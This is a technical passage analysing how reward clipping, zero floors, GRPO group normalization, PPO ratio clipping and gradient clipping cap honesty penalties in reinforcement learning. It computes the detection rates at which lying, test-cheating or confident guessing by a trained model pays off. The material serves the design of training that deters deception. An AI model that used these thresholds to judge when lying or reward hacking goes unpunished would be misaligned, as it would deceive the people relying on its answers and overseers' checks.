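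Hessel and colleagues replaced clipping and several other hand-designed settings with methods that adapt during training, including Pop-Art's rescaling. The new system stayed competitive on 57 Atari games and did much better than the system tuned for Atari on a separate set of 28 control tasks. An agent can therefore keep its updates manageable without clipping, but the comparison changed several settings at once, so it does not isolate the effect of removing clipping.

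Recent work on robot control shows that capping a penalty can help. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, trained simulated machines to reach a target position and stay there. The reward included a speed penalty equal to a weight times the squared speed. In some runs, they capped the squared speed at 4 before applying the weight. The table shows the longest time that two of the machines, Pendubot (a two-link pendulum) and Franka (a robot arm), stayed at the target.

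| Speed penalty | Pendubot | Franka |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.87 s | 14.58 s |
| Weight 1, no cap | 0.018 s | 0.008 s |
| Weight 1, capped | 5.72 s | 9.46 s |

These figures come from one run per setting, but averages over five runs show the same collapse without the cap and the same recovery with it. The collapse occurred because rare moments of very high speed produced enormous penalties, which dominated the training of the network that predicts future rewards. For the pendulum, the cap reduced that network's mean squared error from about 26 million to about 1,000.

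The machines did best without any speed penalty, so the cap mainly limited the damage from a term they did not need. A penalty was needed in a variant of the arm task where the reward specified only the position and orientation of the gripper. Without one, the arm reached the target but kept moving its other joints, and it met the speed requirement in only 9 percent of time steps. A penalty with a weight of 0.001 raised this to 78 percent. An honesty penalty is needed for a similar reason, because an agent that lies successfully receives the full task reward and nothing else in the reward discourages lying. The small weight was enough for the arm because the simulator measures speed at every step, whereas a lie detector misses some lies.

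Language-model training also often uses small, fixed reward scales. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes one method that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and a negative reward for a wrong answer. The negative reward is −1 when the user asks for at least 50 percent confidence.

### What clipping does to a large honesty penalty

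Suppose a lie earns a task reward of 1, honest work earns 0, and the designer sets the penalty weight λ to 10 because detection is rare. A caught lie should then score 1 − 10, or −9. A lie that the detector catches with probability q earns 1 − 10q on average, so lying earns less than honest work once q exceeds 10 percent.

If the program clips the total to the range from −1 to 1, a caught lie scores −1. A lie now earns

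(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

on average, and q must exceed 50 percent. If the program clips each part of the reward before adding them, the task reward remains 1, the penalty shrinks from 10 to 1, and a caught lie scores 0. That is what honest work earns, so lying pays at any detection rate below 100 percent and breaks even at 100. A floor of zero on the total has the same effect, since it turns −9 into 0.

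The last column of the table repeats the calculation for honest work that succeeds 30 percent of the time and that the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of the time.

| Treatment of the reward (λ = 10) | Score of a caught lie | Detection needed if honest work earns 0 | Detection needed if honest work succeeds 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | −9 | 10% | 12% |
| Total clipped to [−1, 1] | −1 | 50% | 38% |
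| Each part clipped to [−1, 1], then added | 0 | none is enough | 75% |
| Total floored at 0 | 0 | none is enough | 72% |

In the last three rows, raising λ from 10 to 1,000 changes nothing. The effective penalty is the difference between the scores of an uncaught and a caught lie. If the total cannot fall below −m, the effective penalty is λ or 1 + m, whichever is smaller. Without false flags, and with λ large enough to reach the limit, deterrence requires

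q > (1 − h)/(1 + m),

where h is again the average reward of honest work. To let a detector that catches one lie in ten deter when h is 0, the range has to extend below −9.

The formula matches the case of a court that can seize an offender's gain as well as their assets. The lie's reward of 1 corresponds to the gain, and m to the assets. With a floor of zero, the policy is like a thief who owns only what they have stolen. The court can take back the loot, but this leaves the thief no worse off than before the theft. Clipping each part of the reward separately is more like a statute that caps the fine, because the cap applies to the penalty regardless of the rest of the reward.

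Some programs apply limits at several stages. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) describes training on several criteria at once, with each criterion's score expressed in standard deviations from the group's mean. The program clips these scores to the range from −5 to 5, combines them and clips the result again. In a group of eight outputs, no score can be more than about 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, so the first clip never takes effect. A designer has to follow the whole calculation to find out which limits do take effect.

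A clip can do more harm when the detector gives graded scores. In the coding runs of Jiang and colleagues, the average score was 0.88 for successful cheats and 0.16 for failed programs. If every program had the average score for its type, then with λ = 2 a successful cheat would get 1 − 1.76, or −0.76, and a failure would get −0.32, so failing honestly would be better. With λ = 10, the totals would be −7.8 and −1.6, but a clip at −1 would make them equal. With this clip, cheats reach the limit at λ of about 2.3, where the advantage of honest failure is largest, at 0.64. Raising λ further increases the punishment only for honest programs, and the advantage disappears at 6.25.

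### Rescaling and smooth limits

A designer can fit rewards into a fixed range without making different outcomes equal. The program can add λ to the penalized reward and divide by 1 + λ:

(R − λψ + λ)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 10, an uncaught lie scores 1, a caught lie 0.09 and an honest failure 0.91. Every score lies between 0 and 1, yet the detection rate needed to deter lying is still 10 percent. The penalty weakens when different totals are given the same score, which a fixed range does not require. But the designer must divide a fixed range between rewarding good work and punishing lies. Here honest success scores only 0.09 more than honest failure, a tenth of the 0.91 that a lie loses when caught.

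Other designers pass the total through a function that levels off gradually. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The logistic function, a common S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, produces numbers between 0 and 1. With both functions, a worse total always gets a lower score, but the differences between scores soon become negligible as totals move away from 0. The table shows the detection rate needed when honest work always has a total of 0.

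| Penalty weight λ | No limit | Tanh | Logistic function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 43% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 43% | 32% |

Both functions do better than a hard clip at −1 and 1, because they compress the lie's gain as well as its penalty. They still set a minimum detection rate that no λ can lower.

Smooth limits are common in robotics, where they often apply to individual reward terms rather than the total. Zhang and colleagues used tanh for the distance from the target in three of their seven tasks. In LeggedGym-Ex, a robot-walking software package, the documentation page *legged_robot_config.py* gives the default reward for matching a commanded speed as exp(−error²/0.25). The reward is 0.37 for an error of 0.5 meters per second, 0.018 for an error of 1, and almost zero for an error of 2. A robot that is off by 1 meter per second can therefore double its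 error and lose less than 0.02 in reward.

### Robots that learn to fall over

A floor of zero on the total reward is the closest parallel to limited liability, because it limits losses but not gains. There is a good reason to use such a floor in robotics. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot in simulation with a reward that adds up nine weighted terms. Some terms reward following commands, while others penalize high torques, abrupt movements and collisions. An episode lasts up to 20 seconds but ends early if the robot's body touches the ground.

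A robot that has just started learning moves clumsily, so its penalties can exceed its rewards. Suppose it loses 0.5 on each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each step count 1 percent less than the one before, continuing forever is worth −50. Falling over at once ends the episode and is worth about 0, so training teaches the robot to fall. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* traces this problem to the assumption that everything after the end of an episode is worth zero, which can make a failure look valuable.

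The NVIDIA developer forum post *Train Custom Robot Dog with RL Locomotio* may describe a case of this problem. A robot dog's reward rose from very low values to around zero while its episodes shortened to almost nothing. The robot thrashed its legs as soon as it appeared and immediately touched the ground. A mistake in the robot's model could also have caused this, but the calculation predicts both trends.

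Legged_gym, the training code that Rudin and colleagues released, can therefore set negative reward totals to zero. A total of −0.5 on a step then becomes 0, and the robot no longer gains by falling. Once it manages a few steps with a positive total, it earns more reward by staying upright than by falling. According to LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, software derived from legged_gym adds up all the terms before it applies the floor. The option is on by default.

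The floor has the same side effect as an offender's lack of wealth. Once the penalties on a step exceed the rewards, further violations on that step do not reduce the robot's reward. Totals of −0.5 and −5 both become zero. Because the floor applies to each step separately, it can also favor violations concentrated in time. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for following commands, and a violent movement incurs penalties of 5. If the movement takes one step, the robot loses only that step's reward of 1. If the movement takes five steps, with a penalty of 1 on each, the robot loses 5. Companies limit their losses in a similar way when they put their most dangerous business into a subsidiary with few assets.

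Designers have other ways to stop robots from ending episodes early:

- They can add a large penalty for falling. The two-legged robot in *Whleaper* (2025) learned under such a penalty. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces settings for a humanoid robot in which a fall costs 200, while matching the commanded speed earns at most 1 per step. As Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* shows, the penalty does not apply when an episode simply runs out of time.
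- They can multiply terms instead of subtracting penalties. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) multiplies a survival term of 0 or 1 by an efficiency score between 0 and 1. Wasteful movement shrinks the reward but cannot make it negative.
- They can make the end of the episode itself the punishment. In *CaT* (2024), a robot that violates a constraint loses future rewards.

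The penalty for falling has to exceed what the robot expects to lose by carrying on. In the example it must be more than 50, so a penalty of 200 is enough. But if the program adds this penalty before it applies a floor of zero, the floor raises the negative reward to zero, and the robot loses at most one step's reward. The penalty keeps its full size only if the program adds it after applying the floor.

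*CaT* deters violations by threatening to cut off a robot's future rewards, much as the threat of dismissal deters a worker in a well-paid job. At a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that earns 1 per step stands to lose about 100 in discounted future reward, and one that earns 0.1 per step stands to lose about 10. The threat does not deter a robot whose future rewards are negative, because it has nothing to lose.

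Language models can also quit early by submitting an empty answer when honest work earns a negative reward on average. A minimum reward of zero would remove this incentive, but a model caught lying would then lose only the reward it would have gained from the lie.

### Rubrics with negative points

Many developers now train and test language models with rubrics, lists of criteria that a second model checks one by one. Some criteria carry negative points for faults such as dangerous advice. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, uses criteria written by physicians and worth between −10 and 10 points. The score of an answer is

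(sum of the points for all criteria met)/(sum of the positive points available).

Published descriptions disagree about where HealthBench applies its floor. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes clipping each answer's score to the range from 0 to 1. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows the official protocol, allows negative scores for single conversations and clips only the average over all conversations. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports the same for a later version, HealthBench Professional, so the floor most likely applies only to the average.

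The difference matters for a model that is usually helpful and occasionally harmful. If it scores 0.8 on one conversation and −0.4 on another, its average is 0.2. A floor of zero on each conversation's score would raise the average to 0.4, and the harmful answer would score the same as a useless one.

In training, each answer receives its own reward, so a floor on the average would not bound the individual rewards. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula as a weighted sum, with negative weights for faults, clipped to the range from 0 to 1 for each answer. *OPD Before RL* (2026), however, lets HealthBench scores go negative, and *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) writes the usual weighted sum without a floor.

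One HealthBench question in *OPD Before RL* comes from a user whose neck hurts from looking at a phone. An answer earns 9 points for explaining how to relieve the strain and 6 for suggesting less texting. It loses 5 for not advising the user to see a professional if symptoms such as numbness develop. If these were the only criteria, leaving out this advice would lower the score of an otherwise complete answer from 1 to 0.67. An answer that offers nothing useful would drop from 0 to −0.33 without a floor, but a floor at zero would keep it at 0, so it would receive no penalty for the omission.

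A floor can also make it worthwhile to add a risky claim to a low-scoring answer. Suppose an answer scores 0.1, and adding another claim is equally likely to raise the score by 0.3 or lower it by 0.5. Without a floor, adding the claim lowers the average score from 0.1 to 0. With a floor of zero, the answer scores either 0.4 or 0, so adding the claim raises the average to 0.2. If every answer in a group ends at the floor, the group provides no learning signal for GRPO, as *DCPO* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) points out.

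*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids negative scores by reversing the negative criteria, so that an answer earns points for the absence of a fault. The denominator includes these points. In the neck example, the total available rises from 15 to 20. A complete answer scores 1 with the warning and 0.75 without it, while a useless answer scores 0.25 with the warning and 0 without it. The fault now lowers every answer's score by the same amount. This is the rescaling described earlier, with the sum of the negative points in place of λ.

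Other rubrics take away everything an answer has earned. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a confirmed violation of certain criteria cancels the credit for the final answer and all positive criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. These rules prevent a response from making up for a serious fault by satisfying easier criteria, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies as a weakness of the weighted sum. For a lie, though, they are equivalent to a floor of zero, because a caught lie loses its whole gain and nothing more. To deter lying, the detector must therefore catch more than a share 1 − h of lies.

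A scoring rule can set a separate floor for each component instead of one floor for the total. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) scores answers on five dimensions, and no dimension's score can fall below zero. On three of them, meeting a criterion earns its full points, omitting it earns nothing, and an error subtracts half the points. If such a dimension has seven equally weighted criteria, an answer that meets two and makes four errors scores zero, and a fifth error does not lower the score. A very bad result on one dimension also cannot reduce the credit from another, as it could if only the total had a floor.

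### Guessing when the penalty is capped

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common tests reward a milder form of dishonesty, in which a model states a guess as if it knew the answer. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though possibly less than for an answer of fair quality that contains false claims.

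A penalty F for wrong answers changes this. A model that is right with probability p expects

p − (1 − p)F

from answering and 0 from declining. Answering pays only if p is greater than F/(1 + F). To enforce a confidence threshold t, the test therefore needs a penalty of t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 for 90 percent. If the scale ends at −1 and a correct answer is worth 1, no test can demand more than 50 percent confidence.

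Imperfect graders lower the threshold further. Kalai and colleagues note that when language models do the grading, they sometimes accept a wrong answer as correct. If the grader catches wrong answers with probability q and scores the rest as correct, guessing pays when

p > 1 − 1/(q(1 + F)).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed, perfect grader | Confidence needed, grader catches 80% of errors |
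|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% |
| 3 | 75% | 69% |
| 9 | 90% | 88% |

With a penalty of 1 and a grader that catches no more than half of wrong answers, the threshold is zero and even a pure invention is worth giving. The same 50 percent limit applies to a lie whose total reward the program clips at −1. The row for a penalty of 0.5 also describes the cancer rubric, which deducts half as much for an error as it awards for a correct statement. On those three dimensions, a model with a perfect grader does best by including any claim that it is more than one-third sure of. Once its score has reached zero, it does best by including every claim that could be right.

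The cap matters only relative to the rewards for a correct answer and for "I don't know". A test that gives 1/9 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one also enforces 90 percent confidence, because the penalty is again nine times the gain. If scores cannot be negative, the test can give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.9 for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues mention that partial credit for declining is equivalent to a penalty for errors. A principal who cannot take back the whole prize uses the same method by letting some honest weak claims win. Partial credit requires a grader who can recognize a genuine admission of ignorance, and in this test a correct answer scores only 0.1 more than declining.

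Kalai and colleagues also want tests to state the threshold in the question, as some examinations for people do. A model could then answer at one threshold and decline at a higher one. If the penalty is unstated, the model's developer has to guess which trade-off the test favors. Clipping rewards at −1 during training would defeat the purpose of stating the threshold. The penalties for thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent are 1, 3 and 9, but clipping would reduce them all to 1, so the model would receive the same rewards at all three thresholds.

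Unclipped penalties do not guarantee success either. The training method with rewards of 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t) draws a random threshold for each question, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* finds that the size of the rewards does little to directly help the model distinguish between thresholds. The paper's own method adds a schedule for choosing thresholds during training, and a single model then learned to answer or decline according to the threshold in the prompt.

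## Normalization and limits on each policy update

Other parts of training can limit an honesty penalty even when the reward has no clip or floor. Most training programs rescale rewards before using them, and many limit how far one batch of outputs can move the policy. Some forms of rescaling are harmless, but the form GRPO uses can weaken a rare penalty as much as a clip does.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

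Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, because it multiplies every policy's average reward by that number. Only the ratio of penalty to gain matters. Dividing a gain of 1 and a penalty of 10 by the same number keeps this ratio, but clipping their total from −9 to −1 changes it, because it reduces the effective penalty from 10 to 2.

The rule that scaling rewards leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't cover how quickly training finds that policy. In the simplest methods, multiplying rewards by ten makes each update ten times as large, just as multiplying the learning rate by ten would. Many programs also penalize the policy for drifting from the original model. Unless the designer scales this penalty too, larger rewards make it less important.

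The rule also requires the program to divide all rewards by the same number. If it divides a caught lie's reward by a larger number than an uncaught lie's, it changes the ratio of penalty to gain.

### Pop-Art's bound on a single surprise

Van Hasselt and colleagues developed Pop-Art to replace DQN's clipping. It rescales the targets, the estimates of total future reward that a network learns to predict. Pop-Art keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the targets, giving the newest target a weight of β. It updates both before the network learns from the new target, so an extreme target increases the standard deviation that Pop-Art divides it by.

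Let d be the distance between a new target and the old mean, and σ the old standard deviation. After the update, the target is (1 − β)d from the mean, and the variance is (1 − β)(σ² + βd²). The normalized target is therefore

√(1 − β) × d/√(σ² + βd²).

As d grows, σ² matters less, and the size of the normalized target approaches but never exceeds √((1 − β)/β). For β = 0.0001, the normalized target always lies between about −100 and 100. If earlier targets had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a target of −10 becomes −9.95, −100 becomes −71, and −1,000 becomes −99.5.

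This bound limits how much one surprising penalty can change the network, but not what the network eventually learns. Whenever Pop-Art changes the scale, it adjusts the network's last layer so that all predictions stay the same in the original units. The agent therefore still compares actions in game points, and repeated penalties can move its predictions toward the true average. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained on clipped rewards valued a ghost no more than a pellet, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of 57 Atari games.

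### The penalty in a group of eight

GRPO computes a new mean and standard deviation for every prompt. Suppose a group contains three honest passes with a reward of 1, four honest failures with a reward of 0, and one caught lie with a reward of 1 − λ. The table lists the advantages computed with the population standard deviation, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025).

| Penalty weight λ | Caught lie | Honest pass | Honest failure | Gap between pass and failure |
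|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.77 | 1.29 | −0.77 | 2.07 |
| 2 | −1.89 | 1.13 | −0.38 | 1.51 |
| 10 | −2.62 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 100 | −2.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

At λ = 1, the lie gets the same advantage as an honest failure. Raising λ to 2 makes the lie's advantage more than twice as negative, but raising it from 10 to 100 makes it only about 1 percent more negative. The advantage cannot fall below −√7, or about −2.65, at any value of λ.

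This limit follows from the normalization. The advantages in a group of n outputs add up to zero, and their squares add up to n. If one output has advantage a, the other n − 1 must add up to −a, and their squares must add up to at least a²/(n − 1). Therefore a² + a²/(n − 1) cannot exceed n, so a cannot exceed √(n − 1) in size. The limit rises to 3.9 for 16 outputs and 7.9 for 64. *OR Else* points out that the estimates also depend on which standard deviation the program uses. Dividing by the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger, lowers the limit for eight outputs to 2.47.

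A large λ also weakens the training signal for solving the task. At λ = 1, the advantage of a pass is 2.07 higher than that of an honest failure, but at λ = 10 the gap is only 0.32. Once λ exceeds 4, the group's mean reward is below zero and honest failures get a positive advantage, so training makes them more probable. At λ = 100, the policy learns from this group to avoid the lie but learns very little about solving the problem.

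When several outputs are caught lies, the update discourages each one less. With a very large λ, a caught lie has an advantage of −2.65 if it is the only one among eight outputs, −1 if there are four, and −0.38 if there are seven. If all eight outputs are caught lies, every advantage is zero.

Yang and colleagues address the last case by also comparing outputs with all the model's outputs for the same prompt earlier in training. If the group in the table, with λ = 2, came first and the next group for that prompt consisted of eight caught lies, each of those eight lies would get an advantage of about −0.4. The correction shrinks as the prompt comes up more often, and it remains zero if the model has produced only caught lies for that prompt.

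The opposite problem arises when the rewards in a group are almost identical. Suppose all eight programs are honest and pass their tests, and the detector gives seven of them a score of 0.02 and one a score of 0.04. With λ = 0.5, their rewards differ by only 0.01, but normalization gives the program with the lower reward an advantage of −2.65, as if it were a lie with an enormous penalty. This happens because the size of the difference between rewards has no effect on the advantages when a group has only two different rewards.

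### How normalization raises the required detection rate

A designer who sets a large λ because detection is rare relies on a few heavy penalties to outweigh the rewards from many undetected lies. GRPO weakens these penalties by dividing by the group's standard deviation. A large penalty for a caught lie raises its group's standard deviation, which reduces the magnitude of the lie's negative advantage, while groups in which the lie goes undetected keep a small standard deviation.

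Suppose a group has one lie and seven honest failures. If the detector misses the lie, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, and the lie's normalized advantage is +2.65. If the detector catches it and λ is greater than 1, the lie has the only negative reward, and its advantage is −2.65. Its average advantage is therefore 2.65 × (1 − 2q), where q is the detection probability, and this is negative only if q exceeds 50 percent. Clipping the total reward to the range from −1 to 1 produces the same threshold. A larger group does not lower this threshold, because both advantages grow in magnitude by the same factor.

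With three honest passes and four honest failures, an uncaught lie gets an advantage of +1, and a caught lie gets the advantage shown in the earlier table. The next table shows the detection rate at which the lie's average advantage reaches zero.

| Penalty weight λ | Program only subtracts the group's mean | Program also divides by the group's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 56% |
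| 2 | 29% | 35% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.57% | 27% |

The threshold depends on what else is in the group. For example, with four lies and four honest failures, it is about 25 percent when λ is very large. A heavier penalty cannot bring it close to zero in any of these groups.

One remedy is to leave out the division, as some newer versions of GRPO do. Their designers did this to avoid giving too much weight to very easy and very hard questions, but it also restores the trade-off between severity and detection. Another remedy is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends this after testing normalization methods on mathematics problems.

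Each batch contained 1,024 outputs, eight for each of 128 prompts. A single heavily penalized lie in such a batch can get an advantage of about −28, compared with −2.65 under ordinary GRPO. Because all groups in the batch share one divisor, the penalty for a caught lie also keeps its full size relative to the rewards in groups where the lie went undetected. However, one extreme penalty shrinks the advantages of the other 1,023 outputs.

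### Normalizing each reward separately

The calculations above add the task reward and the penalty before normalizing. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that the advantages then depend only on each output's total, so outputs that reach the same total in different ways get the same advantage. At λ = 1, for example, an honest failure and a caught lie both total zero. *Decomposer* (2026) adds that the component with the largest variance can dominate the advantage even if the designer meant the others to matter.

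Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalizing each reward within the group first, then multiplying the results by their weights and adding them up. A last step normalizes the sums across the whole batch. In the group with three honest passes, four honest failures and one caught lie, four outputs earn the task reward and four do not, so the normalized task rewards are +1 and −1. The detector flags one output, whose normalized penalty is −2.65, while the other seven get +0.38. Before the last step, the advantages are

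1 − 2.65λ for the lie,

1 + 0.38λ for an honest pass,

−1 + 0.38λ for an honest failure.

The gap between passing and failing is 2 at every λ, and the push against the lie grows with λ. A larger penalty can again make up for a lower detection rate. In the group with one lie and seven honest failures, the lie's average advantage is 2.65 × (1 − qλ), so at λ = 10 any detection rate q above 10 percent makes it negative. The last step divides the advantages in all groups of a batch by the same number, which leaves this comparison mostly intact if batches are large. If penalties dominate a batch, this division still shrinks what the policy learns about the task.

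The designer has to apply λ after the program normalizes the detector's score. If the program multiplies the score by λ first, normalization cancels λ out, and a penalty of 1,000 has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

Normalizing the penalty and the task reward separately also changes their relative weight. Rare events have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it makes them count more. One flag in eight outputs has a standard deviation of 0.33, while four passes in eight have 0.5, so the flag counts 1.5 times as much relative to the task reward as it would without normalization. With one flag and 32 passes among 64 outputs, it counts four times as much. Separate normalization can also hurt honest outputs. If the task rewards in a group differ, ordinary GRPO keeps small, noisy differences between detector scores small, whereas separate normalization scales them up to the size of a real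 signal in every group.

The experiments in *GDPO* used rewards for correctness, format and length, so they test the method but not its effect on honesty. In one test, a seven-billion-parameter model earned a point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word pieces from which a language model builds text). Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers to a hard competition test were too long, but lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference. The length limit was much easier to learn than the mathematics. When both rewards had the same weight, a smaller model reached the maximum length score within roughly the first 100 of 500 training steps. The weight assigned to a reward can therefore be a poor guide to its effect, even without a clip.

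In another test, the researchers trained small models to call software tools in a fixed format. Averaged over five runs of the smaller model, 81 percent of answers were in the correct format with separate normalization and 76 percent with ordinary GRPO. When they left out the division by the standard deviation, 0 percent of answers were in the correct format, although the model still learned to choose tools. Leaving out the division avoids one problem but can evidently cause others when a program adds up several rewards.

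### Limits on how far one update can go

Once the program has computed an advantage, it still has to decide how much to change the policy. PPO, the method from which GRPO took its update rule, often takes several steps on the same batch of outputs. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limit these steps by tracking the ratio r between an action's current probability and its probability when the program sampled it. For a language model, each token is an action. With advantage A, the program maximizes the average of

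min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

The constant ε is often 0.2. With that value, if A is negative, lowering r improves the first expression, but once r falls below 0.8 the second one applies and stays constant. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) shows that the sample then contributes nothing to the update. If A is positive, the same happens when r rises above 1.2.

A bad sample therefore stops affecting the update once its token has lost 20 percent of its probability, regardless of the size of its advantage. A larger penalty only makes the probability reach that limit in fewer or larger steps. Suppose a lie depends on a single token with a probability of 50 percent, and each round of sampling includes the lie and cuts this probability by exactly 20 percent of its current value. The probability then falls below 1 percent after 18 rounds, whether the penalty is 2 or 1,000.

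The limit is less exact in real training. The clip only stops further pushes once the probability has passed the limit, so a single large step can carry the probability well below it. Other samples can also continue to move the same weights. If the program takes just one step per batch, r is 1 when it computes the update, so the clip has no effect.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without any limit, it was −0.39, because in one task the trained policy ended up much worse than a random one. It is therefore hard to use each batch several times without limiting the updates.

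A fixed ε is especially restrictive for rare behavior. A token with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent before the clip stops it, which slows training if honest answers start out rare. Yang and colleagues make the limits depend on the token's original probability. With their formula and the same ε, the token could rise to 5 percent.

The clip does not limit every sample's effect on the update. If an action with a negative advantage has become more probable since the program sampled it, the minimum selects r × A, which has no lower bound. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in training a system to play the video game Honor of Kings. Many of the samples came from older versions of the policy, so r could be very large. Suppose an action with an advantage of −2 had a probability of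 1 percent when sampled and now has 10 percent. Then r is 10 and the action's term is −20, so the sample affects the update ten times as strongly as a fresh sample with the same advantage.

Their dual-clip PPO adds a floor of c × A for negative advantages, with c = 3. Once the term reaches that floor, which is −6 in the example, it no longer changes with r, so the sample has no effect on the update. If a lie has become more than three times as probable since the program sampled it, that sample therefore can't correct it, and the program has to sample the lie again. Yang and colleagues use a similar limit of 10 on the ratio.

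Many programs apply one more limit, gradient-norm clipping. The gradient is a list of changes computed from a batch, one for each weight in the network, and its norm is its overall length. If the norm exceeds a maximum, often 1, the program scales the whole gradient down to that maximum. This keeps the direction of the update but limits the combined contribution of the penalty and the task to the maximum norm.

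Suppose the task's part of the gradient has length 1, the penalty's part has length λ, and the two are at right angles. With a maximum of 1, the program makes these changes:

| Penalty weight λ | Change due to the penalty | Change due to the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Raising the penalty weight λ from 1 to 10 increases the penalty's effect by about 40 percent and cuts the task's effect to a seventh. Clipping the gradient norm also weakens rare penalties, because a batch with one enormous penalty can't move the weights further than any other batch that reaches the maximum.

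### Rare severe penalties and frequent mild ones

In Becker's argument for high fines and sparse policing, two penalties are equivalent if their expected values are equal. Suppose one detector catches 1 percent of lies with a penalty of λ = 100, and another catches 50 percent with λ = 2. The expected penalty per lie is 1 in both cases, but the variance, q(1 − q)λ² for detection probability q, is 99 for the first detector and 1 for the second.

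This variance matters in law only to people who are not risk neutral, but in training it adds noise to the only information the policy receives. To estimate the average penalty with a standard error of 0.1, a program would need 9,900 lies in the first case and 100 in the second.

Every limit described so far mainly weakens the rare, severe penalty. A cap of 10 cuts the severe penalty's expected value from 1 to 0.1 and leaves the frequent, mild one unchanged. GRPO produces an even larger difference. If an uncaught lie earns 1 and honest work earns 0, either penalty should exactly cancel the gain on average. In a group with one lie and seven honest failures, the lie's average advantage is zero with the frequent penalty but +2.59 with the rare one, nearly as high as with no detector.

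Rare extremes can slow learning even without a cap. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a small network to convert binary numbers between 0 and 1,023 into their numeric values, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Without normalization, the best step size was a tenth of the best one with Pop-Art, because the rare example disrupted learning too much at larger step sizes. With such small steps, the network learned very little from the ordinary examples. The same could happen to a policy learning a task if an occasional penalty is a hundred times larger than the usual reward.

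Large batches reduce the noise. In a batch with 1,024 lies, the average penalty has a standard deviation of about 0.31 under the rare scheme, compared with 0.03 under the frequent one. But only about ten of those lies incur a penalty. The update makes everything in those ten outputs less probable, including their topic and wording, while the other thousand lies receive their full reward. A heavier penalty also strengthens the incentive to switch to lies that the detector misses.

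## Constrained training and other ways to make a bounded penalty suffice

A designer who fixes the penalty weight before training has to guess how accurate the detector will be and how much reward honest work will earn, and both change as the policy learns. In constrained RL, the designer instead sets a limit on dishonesty, and the training program searches for the penalty weight that keeps the policy within that limit.

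### Letting training set the penalty

Let R be the policy's average task reward and C its average cost of dishonesty, here the share of its answers that a detector flags. The designer chooses a ceiling d, and the program looks for the policy with the highest R among those with C ≤ d. The usual method combines the two averages into one expression, the Lagrangian:

R − μ(C − d).

The Lagrange multiplier μ is a penalty weight that cannot be negative. The program alternates between improving the policy for the current μ and updating μ itself:

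new μ = max(0, μ + η(C − d)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the ceiling and falls while it stays below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a learned price of violating the constraint.

Suppose, as before, that a successful lie earns 1, honest work earns 0.3 on average, and the detector flags 90 percent of lies and 5 percent of honest outputs. Honest work has the higher expected reward once the penalty weight μ exceeds 0.82. If μ starts at zero, the ceiling on flagged outputs is 10 percent, and the step size is 0.5, a policy that always lies raises μ by 0.4 per update. After three updates μ is 1.2, which is above the threshold, and the designer never had to calculate that threshold.

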